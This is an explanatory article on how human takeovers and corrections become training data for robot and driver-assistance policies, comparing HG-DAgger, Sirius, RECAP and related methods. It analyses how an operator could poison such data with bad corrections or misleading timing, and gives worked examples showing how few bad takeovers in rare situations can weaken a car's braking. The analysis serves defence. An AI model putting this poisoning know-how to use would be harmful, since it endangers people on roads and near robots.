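# Malicious driver takeovers and operator corrections as poisoned imitation-learning data

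## How a human takeover becomes training data

Robots and driver-assistance systems often learn from the people who supervise them. When something seems to be going wrong, a person takes control and steers the car or moves the robot's arm until the trouble is past. The machine records what the person did, and engineers train the next version of its software on the recording. They assume that the person knew better than the machine, which is often true, but the recording doesn't guarantee it. A person who takes control in bad faith leaves the same kind of data as one who prevents a crash.

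### Policies and behavior cloning

The software that engineers retrain this way is a policy, a learned function that turns what a robot or car senses into what it does. A driving policy might take in the car's speed, lane position and distance to the next obstacle, and output a steering angle and a target speed several times a second. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* that the method is appealing because people can demonstrate many tasks that they could not write as a program.

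Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. A person performs the task while a recorder stores pairs of what the machine sensed and what the person did at that moment. Supervised learning then fits a function that predicts the action from the observation. Nobody has to model the physics of the car or define a score for success. However, the recorded action is the only standard during training, so any departure from it counts as an error, even if the person performed badly.

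A well-known weakness of behavior cloning is that errors can compound, because each action changes what the policy senses next. If a cloned policy drifts slightly toward the edge of the road, its next action is likely to be worse, because the human driver never drifted there and the data contain no example of how to get back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action in situations that the human's own driving produced, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. In the worst case, one early mistake spoils nearly every later step, and the expected number can reach T²ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes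 instead of 0.1.

That bound suits problems with a small set of discrete actions. Errors can grow even faster when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and joint positions do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some control problems, a smooth, deterministic policy trained only on an expert's recordings makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps small disturbances by itself.

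Engineers can limit compounding error without a human standing by to take over. Many robot policies now predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before sensing again. Some teams also add random noise to the human's actions during recording, so that the data include small deviations and the recoveries from them. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that chunking prevents exponential growth in error when a system is stable without any control, and that added noise prevents it in less stable systems. The proofs assume that the expert's control brings the system back on course after a disturbance. Takeovers are therefore one of several remedies for compounding error, but they happen anyway on machines that a person already supervises.

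### DAgger and HG-DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which begins with behavior cloning. The learner then performs the task itself, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the full dataset, and repeats the cycle. The learner's mistakes thus determine which situations the expert labels.

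One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A human supplied joystick positions, and the policy adjusted its steering five times a second based on the screen image. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps all looked alike and contained almost no recoveries. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the policy stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds.

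The theory behind DAgger bounds the learned policy's cost over T steps by the expert's cost plus roughly uTε, where ε is the policy's error rate in the situations that arise during training and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls everything afterward. If the expert can recover quickly, u stays small and errors grow in proportion to T instead of T². Because the bound is relative to the expert's cost, labels from somebody who drives badly on purpose allow a policy that drives as badly as that person.

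DAgger is also awkward for people. At every time step, the original scheme randomly selects either the expert's action or the learner's action to control the machine, and the probability of selecting the expert's falls from round to round, as Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) describe in *DropoutDAgger*. A human driver's steering therefore takes effect only some of the time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that people experience this as lag in the controls, start to overcorrect, and end up providing poor labels.

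Their alternative, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), lets the person decide when to take over. The learner drives until the expert judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The expert then takes sole control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the learner. Only the expert's actions from those periods join the training data. From here on, a takeover is any moment when a person seizes control from a running policy, and a correction is the set of actions the person then performs and the system records.

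Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 meters apart, both in simulation and with a real car facing simulated obstacles. Behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same 10,000 human actions and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the real car, a safety driver monitored the road while a second driver supplied corrections through an extra wheel and pedals. For HG-DAgger, the second driver took control by turning that wheel and returned it by pressing a button. On the test layouts, the behavior-cloning policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, the DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that the car data are too few to support statistical conclusions, but their simulations showed the same pattern. They also note that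 the method does not suit tasks where a person cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

HG-DAgger also uses the timing of a takeover. The learner is a group of neural networks whose outputs differ more in less familiar situations. The system logs the size of this difference each time the person takes control, then averages the last quarter of the log to set a threshold for danger. The threshold worked well with cooperative drivers. In simulation, collisions were about 12 times as frequent when the policy started above the threshold as when it started below. The formula implies that a person who took control at misleading moments would shift the threshold even if the recorded driving was flawless.

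In some later methods the machine triggers the handover, partly because constant watching tires the person. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) computes in advance the range of situations that an expert normally passes through, and calls on the expert when the learner leaves that range. Who controls the timing also matters for abuse, because under human gating a person picks both the moment and the action, whereas a machine-triggered handover leaves the person only the action.

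### One takeover, from the controls to the fleet

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of a working pipeline in which up to 96 robots learn a shared policy for tasks such as packaging phones. The team first prepared the policy with a multi-robot form of HG-DAgger, and the robots later learned from their own successful runs.

Each robot runs the current policy while a human operator watches and can take over. Every frame in the log carries a flag that is 1 if the operator supplied the action and 0 if the policy did. If the attempt succeeds, the system stores the entire run with its flags.

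The policy predicts actions in chunks of typically 30 steps, or about one second. The software then selects a chunk as a training target only if a human supplied every action in it. It also skips the first few possible starting points in each takeover, because people tend to hesitate or jerk the controls when they take over.

Training pulls the policy toward the chunks that remain. Yu and colleagues noticed that between 5 and 10% of the samples produced a much larger training loss than the rest, which means that the policy's output was far from its human target. They leave the highest-loss samples out of each update and weight the rest equally, but they warn that a large loss does not show that the human was wrong. A correction that the policy badly needs might also produce a large loss. Other teams build the mixture differently. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained the model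 in *π\*0.6* (2025) on demonstrations, the robot's own runs and human corrections together. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots for shops, gives every correction a positive training signal, whatever its estimated value.

Finally, the training computers send the updated policy back to the robots at regular intervals while collection continues. A correction on one robot can therefore change the behavior of robots the operator has never touched.

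This pipeline offers some accidental protection against a dishonest operator. Because the system keeps only successful runs, a harmful correction can enter the training data only if the run still succeeds. The loss filter might also discard an action that differs wildly from what the policy would have done. But Yu and colleagues say their filters are meant to remove hesitation, abrupt movements and outlying samples, and the log records whether a human was in control but not which human. An operator's training share is the fraction of the total training weight that their data receives. With equal weights, it depends on how many usable seconds of takeover they contribute, so an operator who takes over often has more influence on the next policy, whatever their reasons.

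### Who takes over, and why

Three kinds of people are in this position, and "operator" covers them all. A driver sits behind the wheel of an ordinary car with driver assistance. A safety operator rides in a test vehicle to prevent accidents. A teleoperator controls a robot with a remote device, sometimes from another room or city. An employer can train and review safety operators and teleoperators, but a carmaker knows much less about the drivers who buy its cars and why they take over. Tesla now asks drivers on the screen why they took over and offers the answers "Navigation", "Preference", "Discomfort" and "Critical", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026).

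Four cases need to stay apart in what follows:

- In a good correction, the policy was heading for trouble and the person's actions got it out.
- An honest mistake happens when the person means to help and chooses a poor action, or takes over when the policy was doing fine.
- A careless or preference-driven takeover has little to do with the policy's competence. The driver wanted a different lane, or knocked the wheel while reaching for a drink.
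- In a deliberate bad takeover, the person knows a better action and performs a worse one, or seizes control at a misleading moment, so that the policy will learn from it.

Honest mistakes are common enough to matter. *Q-OIL* (2026) asked eight people familiar with teleoperation to supervise a simulated robot on three tasks while it trained. It scored the recorded actions with a reference value function, which estimates how well a task will turn out from a given situation. The human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections. The remaining 30 to 48% did not necessarily fail, because the scores rate single actions and a person can rescue a task despite clumsy ones. But the scores do show that well-meaning, practiced operators often record actions no better than the ones they replace.

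A deliberate bad takeover is a form of data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained policy misbehaves. Unlike most poisoning, it doesn't require the person to break into a computer or edit a file, because their role allows them to take control and the pipeline collects the result by design. In a log like the one Yu and colleagues keep, all four cases carry the same flag. The cases differ in what the person knew and intended, which the log does not record.

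The question, then, is what happens to a policy when some of its takeovers are deliberately bad, and whether weighting people by trust or consistency limits the damage. There are four positions on it:

- Corrections are expert labels: the action a human takes in a takeover is the right one to copy, a premise known here as the expert-label assumption.
- A few bad ones are dangerous: a small number of deliberate bad takeovers can change what the policy does, even when honest corrections far outnumber them.
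- Weight the people: each operator's data should count in proportion to a trust weight, a number based on that operator's record or agreement with others.
- Judge each correction by its consequences: what matters is whether the action improved the outlook for the task, whoever performed it.

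## The case for treating corrections as expert labels

Treating corrections as expert labels can work even when people make a good many mistakes. The person's action only has to be better, most of the time, than what the policy was about to do. This is reasonable to expect, because the person stepped in after watching the policy get into trouble. If it holds, copying corrections improves the policy on average, even though some of them are poor.

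Mistakes in different directions also partly cancel. A policy that minimizes squared error learns the average of the actions that people took in similar situations. Suppose three operators steer 7, 10 and 13 degrees around the same obstacle, and 10 is ideal. The policy learns 10, although two of the three labels were wrong. Averaging doesn't cancel mistakes that are all in the same direction, so it protects better against honest errors than against sabotage.

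The main argument is that people take over where the policy fails, so each corrected second comes from a situation the policy can't yet handle. Most of what a robot records is routine, and a policy that already drives well on an empty straight road learns almost nothing from another hour of it. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, add that human control is expensive to record, and that takeovers concentrate it on the risky moments when the robot needs help. They conclude that these samples should get more weight in training than the rest.

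### Learning from when people do not take over

HG-DAgger trains its policy only on what people do during takeovers. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), argued that this wastes information, because a supervisor who watches a car and leaves it alone is also judging its driving. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assumes that the supervisor considers some range of behavior good enough. It also assumes that the supervisor lets the robot continue within that range, takes over as soon as it leaves, and brings it back.

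The policy assigns a cost to each available action and picks the cheapest. Training adjusts the costs to satisfy three rules, in which B is a fixed threshold (zero in the experiments):

- While the person leaves the policy alone, its actions should cost at most B.
- Just before a takeover, its actions should cost more than B.
- During a takeover, the person's action should cost less than every alternative.

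When a cost breaks a rule, training adds a penalty equal to the size of the breach. For example, if the policy assigned a cost of 0.4 to an action that the person tolerated, the penalty would be 0.4.

Spencer and colleagues showed that a policy can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them. They also showed that the first two rules are enough to train a policy whose record of good-enough behavior is close to the best achievable. In principle, a policy can therefore learn from a log of when somebody pressed the stop button, without any recording of human driving.

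In a test on a tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn, the car trained with Expert Intervention Learning stopped colliding after 311 samples of human control, out of 1,120 in total. HG-DAgger needed only 223 human samples out of 560, but its final policy weaved from side to side. Its score for jerky steering was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. With behavior cloning, the car was still colliding after 1,680 human samples.

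Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to the HG-DAgger data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. A hard swerve might be the right response to an approaching wall, but it's a poor example of ordinary driving. A correction can therefore be a good label for the moment it was made and still harm the policy if the training data contains too little else.

The human driver in this test was told to intervene as consistently as possible, judging by collisions and jerkiness. Spencer and colleagues say that the approach succeeds when the expert is consistent, and that using several experts, or less skilled ones, would require more care. Their method also requires more trust in the supervisor than HG-DAgger does, because it treats inaction as approval. An operator who let the car drive badly without intervening would teach the policy that bad driving is acceptable.

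### Giving corrections half the weight

Intervention Weighted Regression applies the idea to robot arms. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that many arm tasks contain bottlenecks, short stretches where a small deviation ruins the attempt, such as pushing a coffee pod into its slot. People tend to take over when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and to return control once it is through. Their takeovers therefore show where the bottlenecks are and how to get past them.

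Mandlekar and colleagues argue that discarding the robot's own actions, as HG-DAgger does, lets the next policy change too much, so that it begins to fail in new places. Their method keeps the robot's actions as an anchor and gives the human actions more weight. The policy trains on the mixture

q(s, a) ∝ α · ρ_I(s, a) + ρ_R(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. The term ρ_I is how often the pair (s, a) appears among the human samples, and ρ_R is how often it appears among the robot's. The weight α is the number of robot samples divided by the number of human samples. With 900 robot samples and 100 human ones, α is 9, so each human sample counts nine times as much as a robot sample and the two groups contribute equally to training.

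Mandlekar and colleagues derive this scheme as an alternation between two steps. In the first, the operator uses takeovers to shift the dataset toward successful runs without straying far from what the policy already does. In the second, the training software fits the policy to that dataset by behavior cloning. The expert-label assumption enters in the first step, because the derivation assumes the operator is trying to make the task succeed. If the operator had a different goal, the same alternation would move the policy toward that goal instead.

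In the experiments, operators watched a simulated arm in a web browser and controlled it by moving a smartphone through the air. Each operator first recorded 30 full demonstrations to train a starting policy. The researchers then compared adding more full demonstrations with adding the same amount of human data as takeovers spread over three rounds.

| Policy | Success at threading a rod (one operator) | Success with the coffee machine (three operators) |
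|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers, trained with HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers, trained with Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

This is good evidence that a second of correction can be more useful than a second of demonstration, since the amount of human data was equal. But the advantage depended on how the takeovers were used in training. On the threading task, takeovers did no better than demonstrations under either HG-DAgger or a version that kept the robot's actions but left out the extra weight. The unweighted version reached 74.7%, but it reached 86.0% when the researchers trained it on the data gathered with the weighted method. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the data that a better policy and its supervisor collect together, and less from the weights themselves.

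Liu and colleagues refined the weights in Sirius, a system for robots that keep working while they learn. Sirius sorts recorded actions into four classes: full demonstrations, human corrections, ordinary robot actions, and the robot's last 15 actions before a takeover. Those 15 actions span about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time, and probably include the mistake that prompted the takeover, so Sirius gives them a weight of zero. Corrections receive half of the total weight, demonstrations keep a weight equal to their share of the data, and ordinary robot actions get the rest.

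Each sample's weight is its class's new share divided by that class's share of the log. Suppose a log consists of 20% demonstrations, 60% ordinary robot actions, 10% corrections and 10% run-up. A correction gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, a demonstration gets 1, and an ordinary robot action gets 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so a correction counts ten times as much as an ordinary robot action.

Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher on two simulated tasks and 27% higher on two real-robot tasks than the best earlier methods. They varied the share of weight given to corrections and found that success was highest at one half and fell when the share was larger or smaller. They also capped the system's memory at 500 runs and compared ways of choosing which runs to delete. Deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers worked at least as well as keeping everything, even on a task where 500 runs were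 about 15% of the total.

Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on the same data with Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates the value of actions and favors the better ones. It did much worse. Liu and colleagues believe the values were hard to learn because the operator rescued every run, so the data contained only successes. When an operator prevents every failure, the decision to step in may be a better guide to quality than a learned estimate. Each experiment used a single operator, though, and Liu and colleagues warn that the results might reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

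Liu and colleagues say their weights approximate "human trust", but they mean the operator's trust in the robot. In both their method and Intervention Weighted Regression, a sample's weight depends on its class, not on who was at the controls. Both methods therefore magnify the influence that frequent takeovers already give an operator, including a bad one.

### RECAP and its forced-positive rule

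RECAP, which Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025, learns a value function but overrides it for human corrections. The name stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes using RECAP to train a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

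The method repeats three steps. First, robots attempt a task, sometimes watched by an operator who can take over, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Second, the engineers train a value function on all the attempts so far. Each time step subtracts one point and a failure subtracts many more, so in an attempt that is going well, the value is roughly minus the number of steps left. Third, the engineers use the value function to sort actions into better and worse, and train the policy on both.

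The sorting relies on each action's advantage:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(situation after N steps) − V(situation now)

V is the value function, and N is 50 steps, or one second of movement. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps now and 930 a second later. The robot took 50 steps, and the predicted remainder fell by 70, so the advantage is −50 − 930 + 1,000 = 20. If the prediction had stayed at 1,000, the advantage would be −50.

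An action counts as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the engineers choose separately for each task. During training on a specific task, they usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's recent actions pass. A yes-or-no improvement indicator records whether each action passed, and the policy receives it as a short piece of text along with its other inputs. Failed attempts are still useful because the policy learns to associate them with the negative label. When the robot goes to work, the engineers fix the indicator at positive to prompt the policy for good actions.

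RECAP exempts human corrections from the sorting and forces their indicator to positive, whatever advantage the value function would give them. Amin and colleagues found this useful, and consider it reasonable on the assumption that human experts "always provide good corrective actions". Elsewhere they concede that "even expert human operators cannot guarantee a consistent quality of interventions". They add that a takeover disrupts the task, and that people can't easily use corrections to improve subtle things such as overall speed. In their account, corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, while the robot's own practice refines the details.

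They don't explain why the forced label helped. One plausible reason is that a recovery often begins by undoing something, for instance by backing the gripper away from a jammed box. Over a single second, that can look like lost time. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the robot's own actions would then also reject many sound corrections, and the forced label prevents this.

The rule also labels bad corrections as good. RECAP can keep a whole attempt whether or not it succeeded, and the forced label applies to every correction in it. If an operator's correction ruined a task, the value function could learn from the failure that things had gone wrong at that point. The policy would still learn to treat the operator's actions as good, because the system wouldn't use that evidence to relabel the correction.

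Training on the robots' own attempts and the corrections more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every main task except varied laundry, and one ran an espresso machine for 13 hours without stopping. The espresso policy learned from 414 autonomous attempts and 429 that included corrections.

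However, the experiments do not show how much of this improvement came from the corrections, because Amin and colleagues never compare RECAP with and without them or test the forced label against the computed one. They report that the policy for folding T-shirts and shorts completed 50% more items per hour after two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts each, without any corrections. People found this policy hard to correct as it approached the speed of the human data collector. In a factory box-assembly task that used both corrections and autonomous attempts, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting rate after the second.

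The results of a stricter shirt-folding test are harder to interpret. According to the main text, the 97% success rate came from learning without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for that test.

### Rewinding the robot before correcting it

In *Meituan-Robotics-0*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted RECAP at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, and compared it with two other ways of learning from takeovers. They collected the corrections with a procedure called Rollback. When a failure seems close, the operator pauses the robot, picks an earlier moment from the recording, and has the robot retrace its movements to that point. The operator then performs the next part of the task by hand. Each takeover produces two recordings that start from the same place, one of the policy and one of the operator.

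The third method in the comparison, CFG-DAgger, uses these pairs directly, without a value function. CFG stands for classifier-free guidance, which combines two predictions from the same model.

| Method | Human corrections | Policy segments that the operator replaced | Does the outcome of the attempt matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies them, with the same weight as demonstrations | Discards them | Yes: it uses only corrections from successful attempts |
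| RECAP, Meituan version | Always marks them positive | Shows them to the value function as failures | Yes: the policy trains only on successful attempts |
| CFG-DAgger | Always marks them positive | Marks them negative | No |

The first two methods are stricter than Physical Intelligence's version, which also trains the policy on failed attempts. When the Meituan team included failures in its version of RECAP, the policy did worse. Requiring success offers the same partial protection against harmful corrections as the filter in the robot fleet that Yu and colleagues described. But the operator's choices help to decide what counts as a success. When the operator rewinds, the Meituan version of RECAP treats the recording up to the rewind point, followed by the human's continuation, as a successful attempt, and the same recording followed by the policy's original continuation as a failed one.

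CFG-DAgger takes the operator's judgment further still. At each decision, the policy predicts one movement in the style of the corrections and another in the style of the segments that operators replaced. The robot then performs

movement = negative + 1.25 × (positive − negative)

If the two predictions were 8 and 4 degrees, the robot would turn 9 degrees, slightly past the human example and away from the rejected one. An operator who rewound a good run and substituted a worse one would therefore label the good run as the one to avoid and the worse run as the one to imitate.

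CFG-DAgger did best when operators were cooperative. On a task in which the robot plugs in an Ethernet cable, it succeeded in 21 of 30 trials (70%), and the Meituan version of RECAP succeeded in 18 of 30 (60%). That difference is too small to settle which method is better. The gap was wider on a measure of partial progress, where CFG-DAgger scored 0.90 and RECAP scored 0.67. CFG-DAgger also scored above HG-DAgger after every round of data collection.

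Corrections made a more obvious difference in folding garments. The policy trained on 400 demonstrations alone never succeeded, but the success rate rose quickly once the team began adding correction episodes, which eventually numbered 400. Unlike the comparison by Mandlekar and colleagues, this one did not hold the amount of human data constant, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra data.

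### The reply to worries about bad faith

All of these results come from people who were trying to help. Defenders of the expert-label assumption can reply that good intentions are normal, because the people who take over are trained, supervised employees. Amin and colleagues describe their operators as expert teleoperators and thank them in the acknowledgments for collecting the data. An employer can retrain clumsy operators and dismiss a saboteur. An operator who kept ruining tasks would also lower the success rates that the engineers measure after every round.

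On this view, dropping the assumption that corrections are expert labels would do definite harm for an uncertain benefit. Every check on corrections risks throwing out some of the most useful data a robot collects, and in Sirius, trusting the operator worked better than the obvious alternative, a learned value estimate. A company with good reason to trust its staff might sensibly accept the remaining risk of malicious corrections.

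The reply has some force, but it rests on how workplaces usually run, not on a test. Amin and colleagues do not describe how Physical Intelligence trains its operators or reviews their corrections. Supervision also deters bad faith more than it guarantees quality, and the inconsistency that Amin and colleagues concede occurs among expert operators doing their best.

The reply is even weaker when the people making corrections are not a company's own staff. Mandlekar and colleagues call their method "ideal for crowdsourced settings", where contributors might need only a phone and a web browser. The reply does not apply at all to drivers who correct their own cars, because no employer is involved.

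## The case that a few deliberate bad takeovers can change the policy

A malicious operator can mislead training software both by taking over and by choosing not to. The software may learn from what the operator did, where they did it, what the policy was doing just before, and what the policy did while the operator left it alone. The operator can falsify all of these signals. Researchers have tested the methods discussed here with cooperative or simulated supervisors, not with saboteurs, so the case for danger rests mostly on how the methods work, on arithmetic, and on tests in which the supervisor was inconsistent but not malicious.

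### The four signals

The recorded actions are the most direct signal. HG-DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression, Sirius and RECAP all train the policy to reproduce them. If a person takes over and accelerates toward a stopped car, and the recording enters the training data, these methods train the policy to accelerate in that situation.

The operator also chooses when to take over, and this timing determines which moments get extra weight. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore describe the training data as "curated by the human". A cooperative operator steps in at the bottlenecks, but a dishonest one could repeatedly take over on an easy stretch, so that training concentrates there, or could stay out of the situations where the policy most needs help. The recorded driving might be faultless in both cases.

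A takeover also counts against whatever the policy did just before it. Sirius gives zero weight to the robot's last 15 actions. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) labels the last 15 steps as bad, which was about three meters of travel for its small car. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the last step before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning. If a dishonest operator took over while the policy was driving well, Sirius would discard two seconds of good driving, and the other two methods would train the policy to avoid driving that way.

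Even honest operators can cause the wrong actions to be blamed, because they sometimes take over too early or too late. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A takeover that late would leave the original mistake outside Sirius's two-second window, so the policy would go on copying it. A dishonest operator can deliberately choose the timing error that does the most harm.

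How much false blame matters depends on what else the policy learns from. Zhang and colleagues' method subtracts 1 point for a takeover but adds 10 for finishing the task, so the policy can still learn from its successes when some of the blame is false. RLIF uses no task reward, so its only measure of quality is when the operator takes over.

The fourth signal is the approval implied when nobody intervenes, which Expert Intervention Learning uses directly. *MILE* (2025), short for Model-based Intervention Learning, also trains on situations where the person did not step in, on the grounds that earlier methods wasted this feedback. Intervention Weighted Regression and Sirius use the signal less directly, by copying actions that nobody corrected. An operator can falsify it simply by doing nothing when the policy makes a mistake, which leaves no bad correction to find afterward.

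| Method | The person's recorded actions | The policy's actions just before a takeover | The policy's actions while nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies them | Discards them | Discards them |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Copies them, with half the total weight | Copies them | Copies them |
| Sirius | Copies them, with half the total weight | Gives them zero weight | Copies them, with reduced weight |
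| Expert Intervention Learning | Ranks them above the alternatives | Labels them bad | Labels them good enough |
| RECAP | Always marks them positive | Judges them with a value function | Judges them with a value function |
| RLIF | Learns from them without assuming they are good | Penalizes the last one | Gives them no penalty |

HG-DAgger gives a dishonest operator the fewest opportunities for sabotage, but it relies completely on the recorded actions. RLIF can tolerate poor actions, but it needs the operator to be more likely to step in when the policy is doing badly. A saboteur can instead step in more often when the policy is doing well.

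Two simulations by Spencer and colleagues give some idea of how badly timed takeovers affect learning. In one, they varied how badly a car had to drive before a programmed supervisor stepped in. The policy learned very little when the supervisor almost never intervened, because it got almost no signals that it had driven badly and almost no corrections to copy. Intervening too readily wasted samples, because it kept the policy from making mistakes it could have learned from.

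The other simulation used a racing game. The supervisor was a neural network that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike, so it treated some bad situations as good and some good ones as bad. With this supervisor, HG-DAgger and Expert Intervention Learning learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. The final policy also depended heavily on the random seed. Spencer and colleagues attribute the lack of further improvement to the inconsistent supervisor and think a human novice might have a similar effect. The supervisor's errors were not deliberate, and an operator whose errors all pushed in one direction could presumably do more harm with the same number of them, though the simulation did not test this.

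### How extra weight enlarges one operator's share

These signals might still matter when one person's data is mixed with everyone else's, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a dataset holds one million samples, and 50,000 of them (5%) come from takeovers. If one operator supplied 2% of the takeover samples, that is 1,000 samples, or 0.1% of the dataset. At ten samples per second, the operator was in control for only 100 seconds.

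If every sample counts equally, this operator's training share is 0.1%. If the engineers instead resample the data so that takeovers fill half of each batch (the group of samples used for one update), as Intervention Weighted Regression does, the operator still supplies 2% of the takeover samples. The operator's training share therefore rises tenfold, to 1%, without the operator doing anything more.

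In general, let f be the fraction of the data that comes from takeovers, and g the fraction of takeover samples that come from one operator. Then

training share with equal weights = f × g

training share with half of each batch from takeovers = ½ × g

The second formula no longer contains the fraction f. Another million samples of uneventful driving would cut the operator's share almost in half under equal weights but would not change it under resampling, where only more takeovers by other people can reduce it.

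Honest takeovers become scarcer as the policy improves. Liu and colleagues found that the proportion of human control fell from round to round on all four of their tasks, which was one of their aims. A dishonest operator has no reason to take over less often. In the illustration, honest operators supply 49,000 takeover samples. If they supplied half as many in a later dataset and the dishonest operator again supplied 1,000, the dishonest operator would account for 3.9% of the takeover samples and have a training share of nearly 2%.

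Storing corrections in more than one place can have a similar effect. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL, a reinforcement-learning method for robots that uses human takeovers, stores corrections with both its demonstrations and its recent experience. The training software can therefore draw the same correction from either store.

Still, a training share of 1% would do little if the operator spread the bad corrections evenly over ordinary driving, because good examples of the same situations would outweigh them. Suppose the right action is to brake at 3 m/s², and 1% of the weight goes to accelerating at 1 m/s². A policy that learns the average would brake at 2.96 m/s², and nobody would notice. The same share is dangerous when the bad corrections are concentrated in one kind of situation.

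### Twenty corrections for a rare situation

In a second illustration, a situation is so unusual that the dataset contains only 20 corrections for it. Eight are honest and show the right response, which is to brake at 3 m/s². The other 12 come from a dishonest operator and show the car accelerating at 1 m/s². If each lasted five seconds, these 12 would take up 600 of the 1,000 samples from the previous example. They would make up 60% of the corrections for this situation while being only 0.06% of the data.

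What the policy learns depends on how training measures error. With squared error, which Mandlekar and colleagues use, it learns the average. Counting braking as negative, that is

(8 × −3 + 12 × 1) / 20 = −0.6

so the policy brakes at only 0.6 m/s². Nobody ever demonstrated this action. From a speed of 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, a car braking at 3 m/s² stops in about 17 meters, while a car braking at 0.6 m/s² needs about 83.

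Many newer policies learn the distribution of actions in the data and sample from it. Sirius does this with a mixture of several bell curves. The model in *π\*0.6* uses flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action. Such a policy can brake hard or accelerate instead of averaging the two into a weak response. But if it reproduces the data faithfully, it accelerates about 60% of the time. If it sampled independently at three successive decisions, it would brake at all three only about 6% of the time.

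A third option is to minimize the absolute error, which leads the policy to the median, the middle value when the actions are sorted. Statisticians often recommend the median because a few extreme values hardly affect it. It fails here because 12 of the 20 actions are the bad one, so the policy learns exactly that action, accelerating at 1 m/s².

| Bad corrections out of 20 | Policy that learns the average | Policy that samples from the data | Policy that learns the median |
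|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Brakes at 2.6 m/s² | Accelerates 10% of the time | Brakes at 3 m/s² |
| 6 | Brakes at 1.8 m/s² | Accelerates 30% of the time | Brakes at 3 m/s² |
| 12 | Brakes at 0.6 m/s² | Accelerates 60% of the time | Accelerates at 1 m/s² |
| 16 | Accelerates at 0.2 m/s² | Accelerates 80% of the time | Accelerates at 1 m/s² |

The median is the safest choice while bad corrections are in the minority, but it offers no protection once they are in the majority. One person could hardly reach a majority in a common situation. If the dataset held 20,000 corrections for that situation, 12 bad ones would shift the average by about 0.002 m/s². In a rare situation with few corrections, 12 bad takeovers are enough to form a majority.

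Rare situations are vulnerable because few people label them. A safety operator who always drives the same route, or a teleoperator who looks after a single shop, might be the only person who corrects the policy there. People take over where the policy is weak, so the rest of the data also tends to contain few examples of the right action in those situations.

The policy's own record sometimes contains good examples, and giving takeovers extra weight then reduces the influence of those examples. Suppose the dataset also holds 180 samples in which the policy met the rare situation, braked correctly at 3 m/s², and nobody intervened, and that each correction is one sample too. With equal weights, 12 of 200 samples are bad, and a policy that learns the average brakes at 2.76 m/s². With the resampling from the first illustration, each takeover sample counts 19 times as much as an ordinary one.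 The 12 bad samples then carry 41% of the weight, and the policy brakes at about 1.4 m/s².

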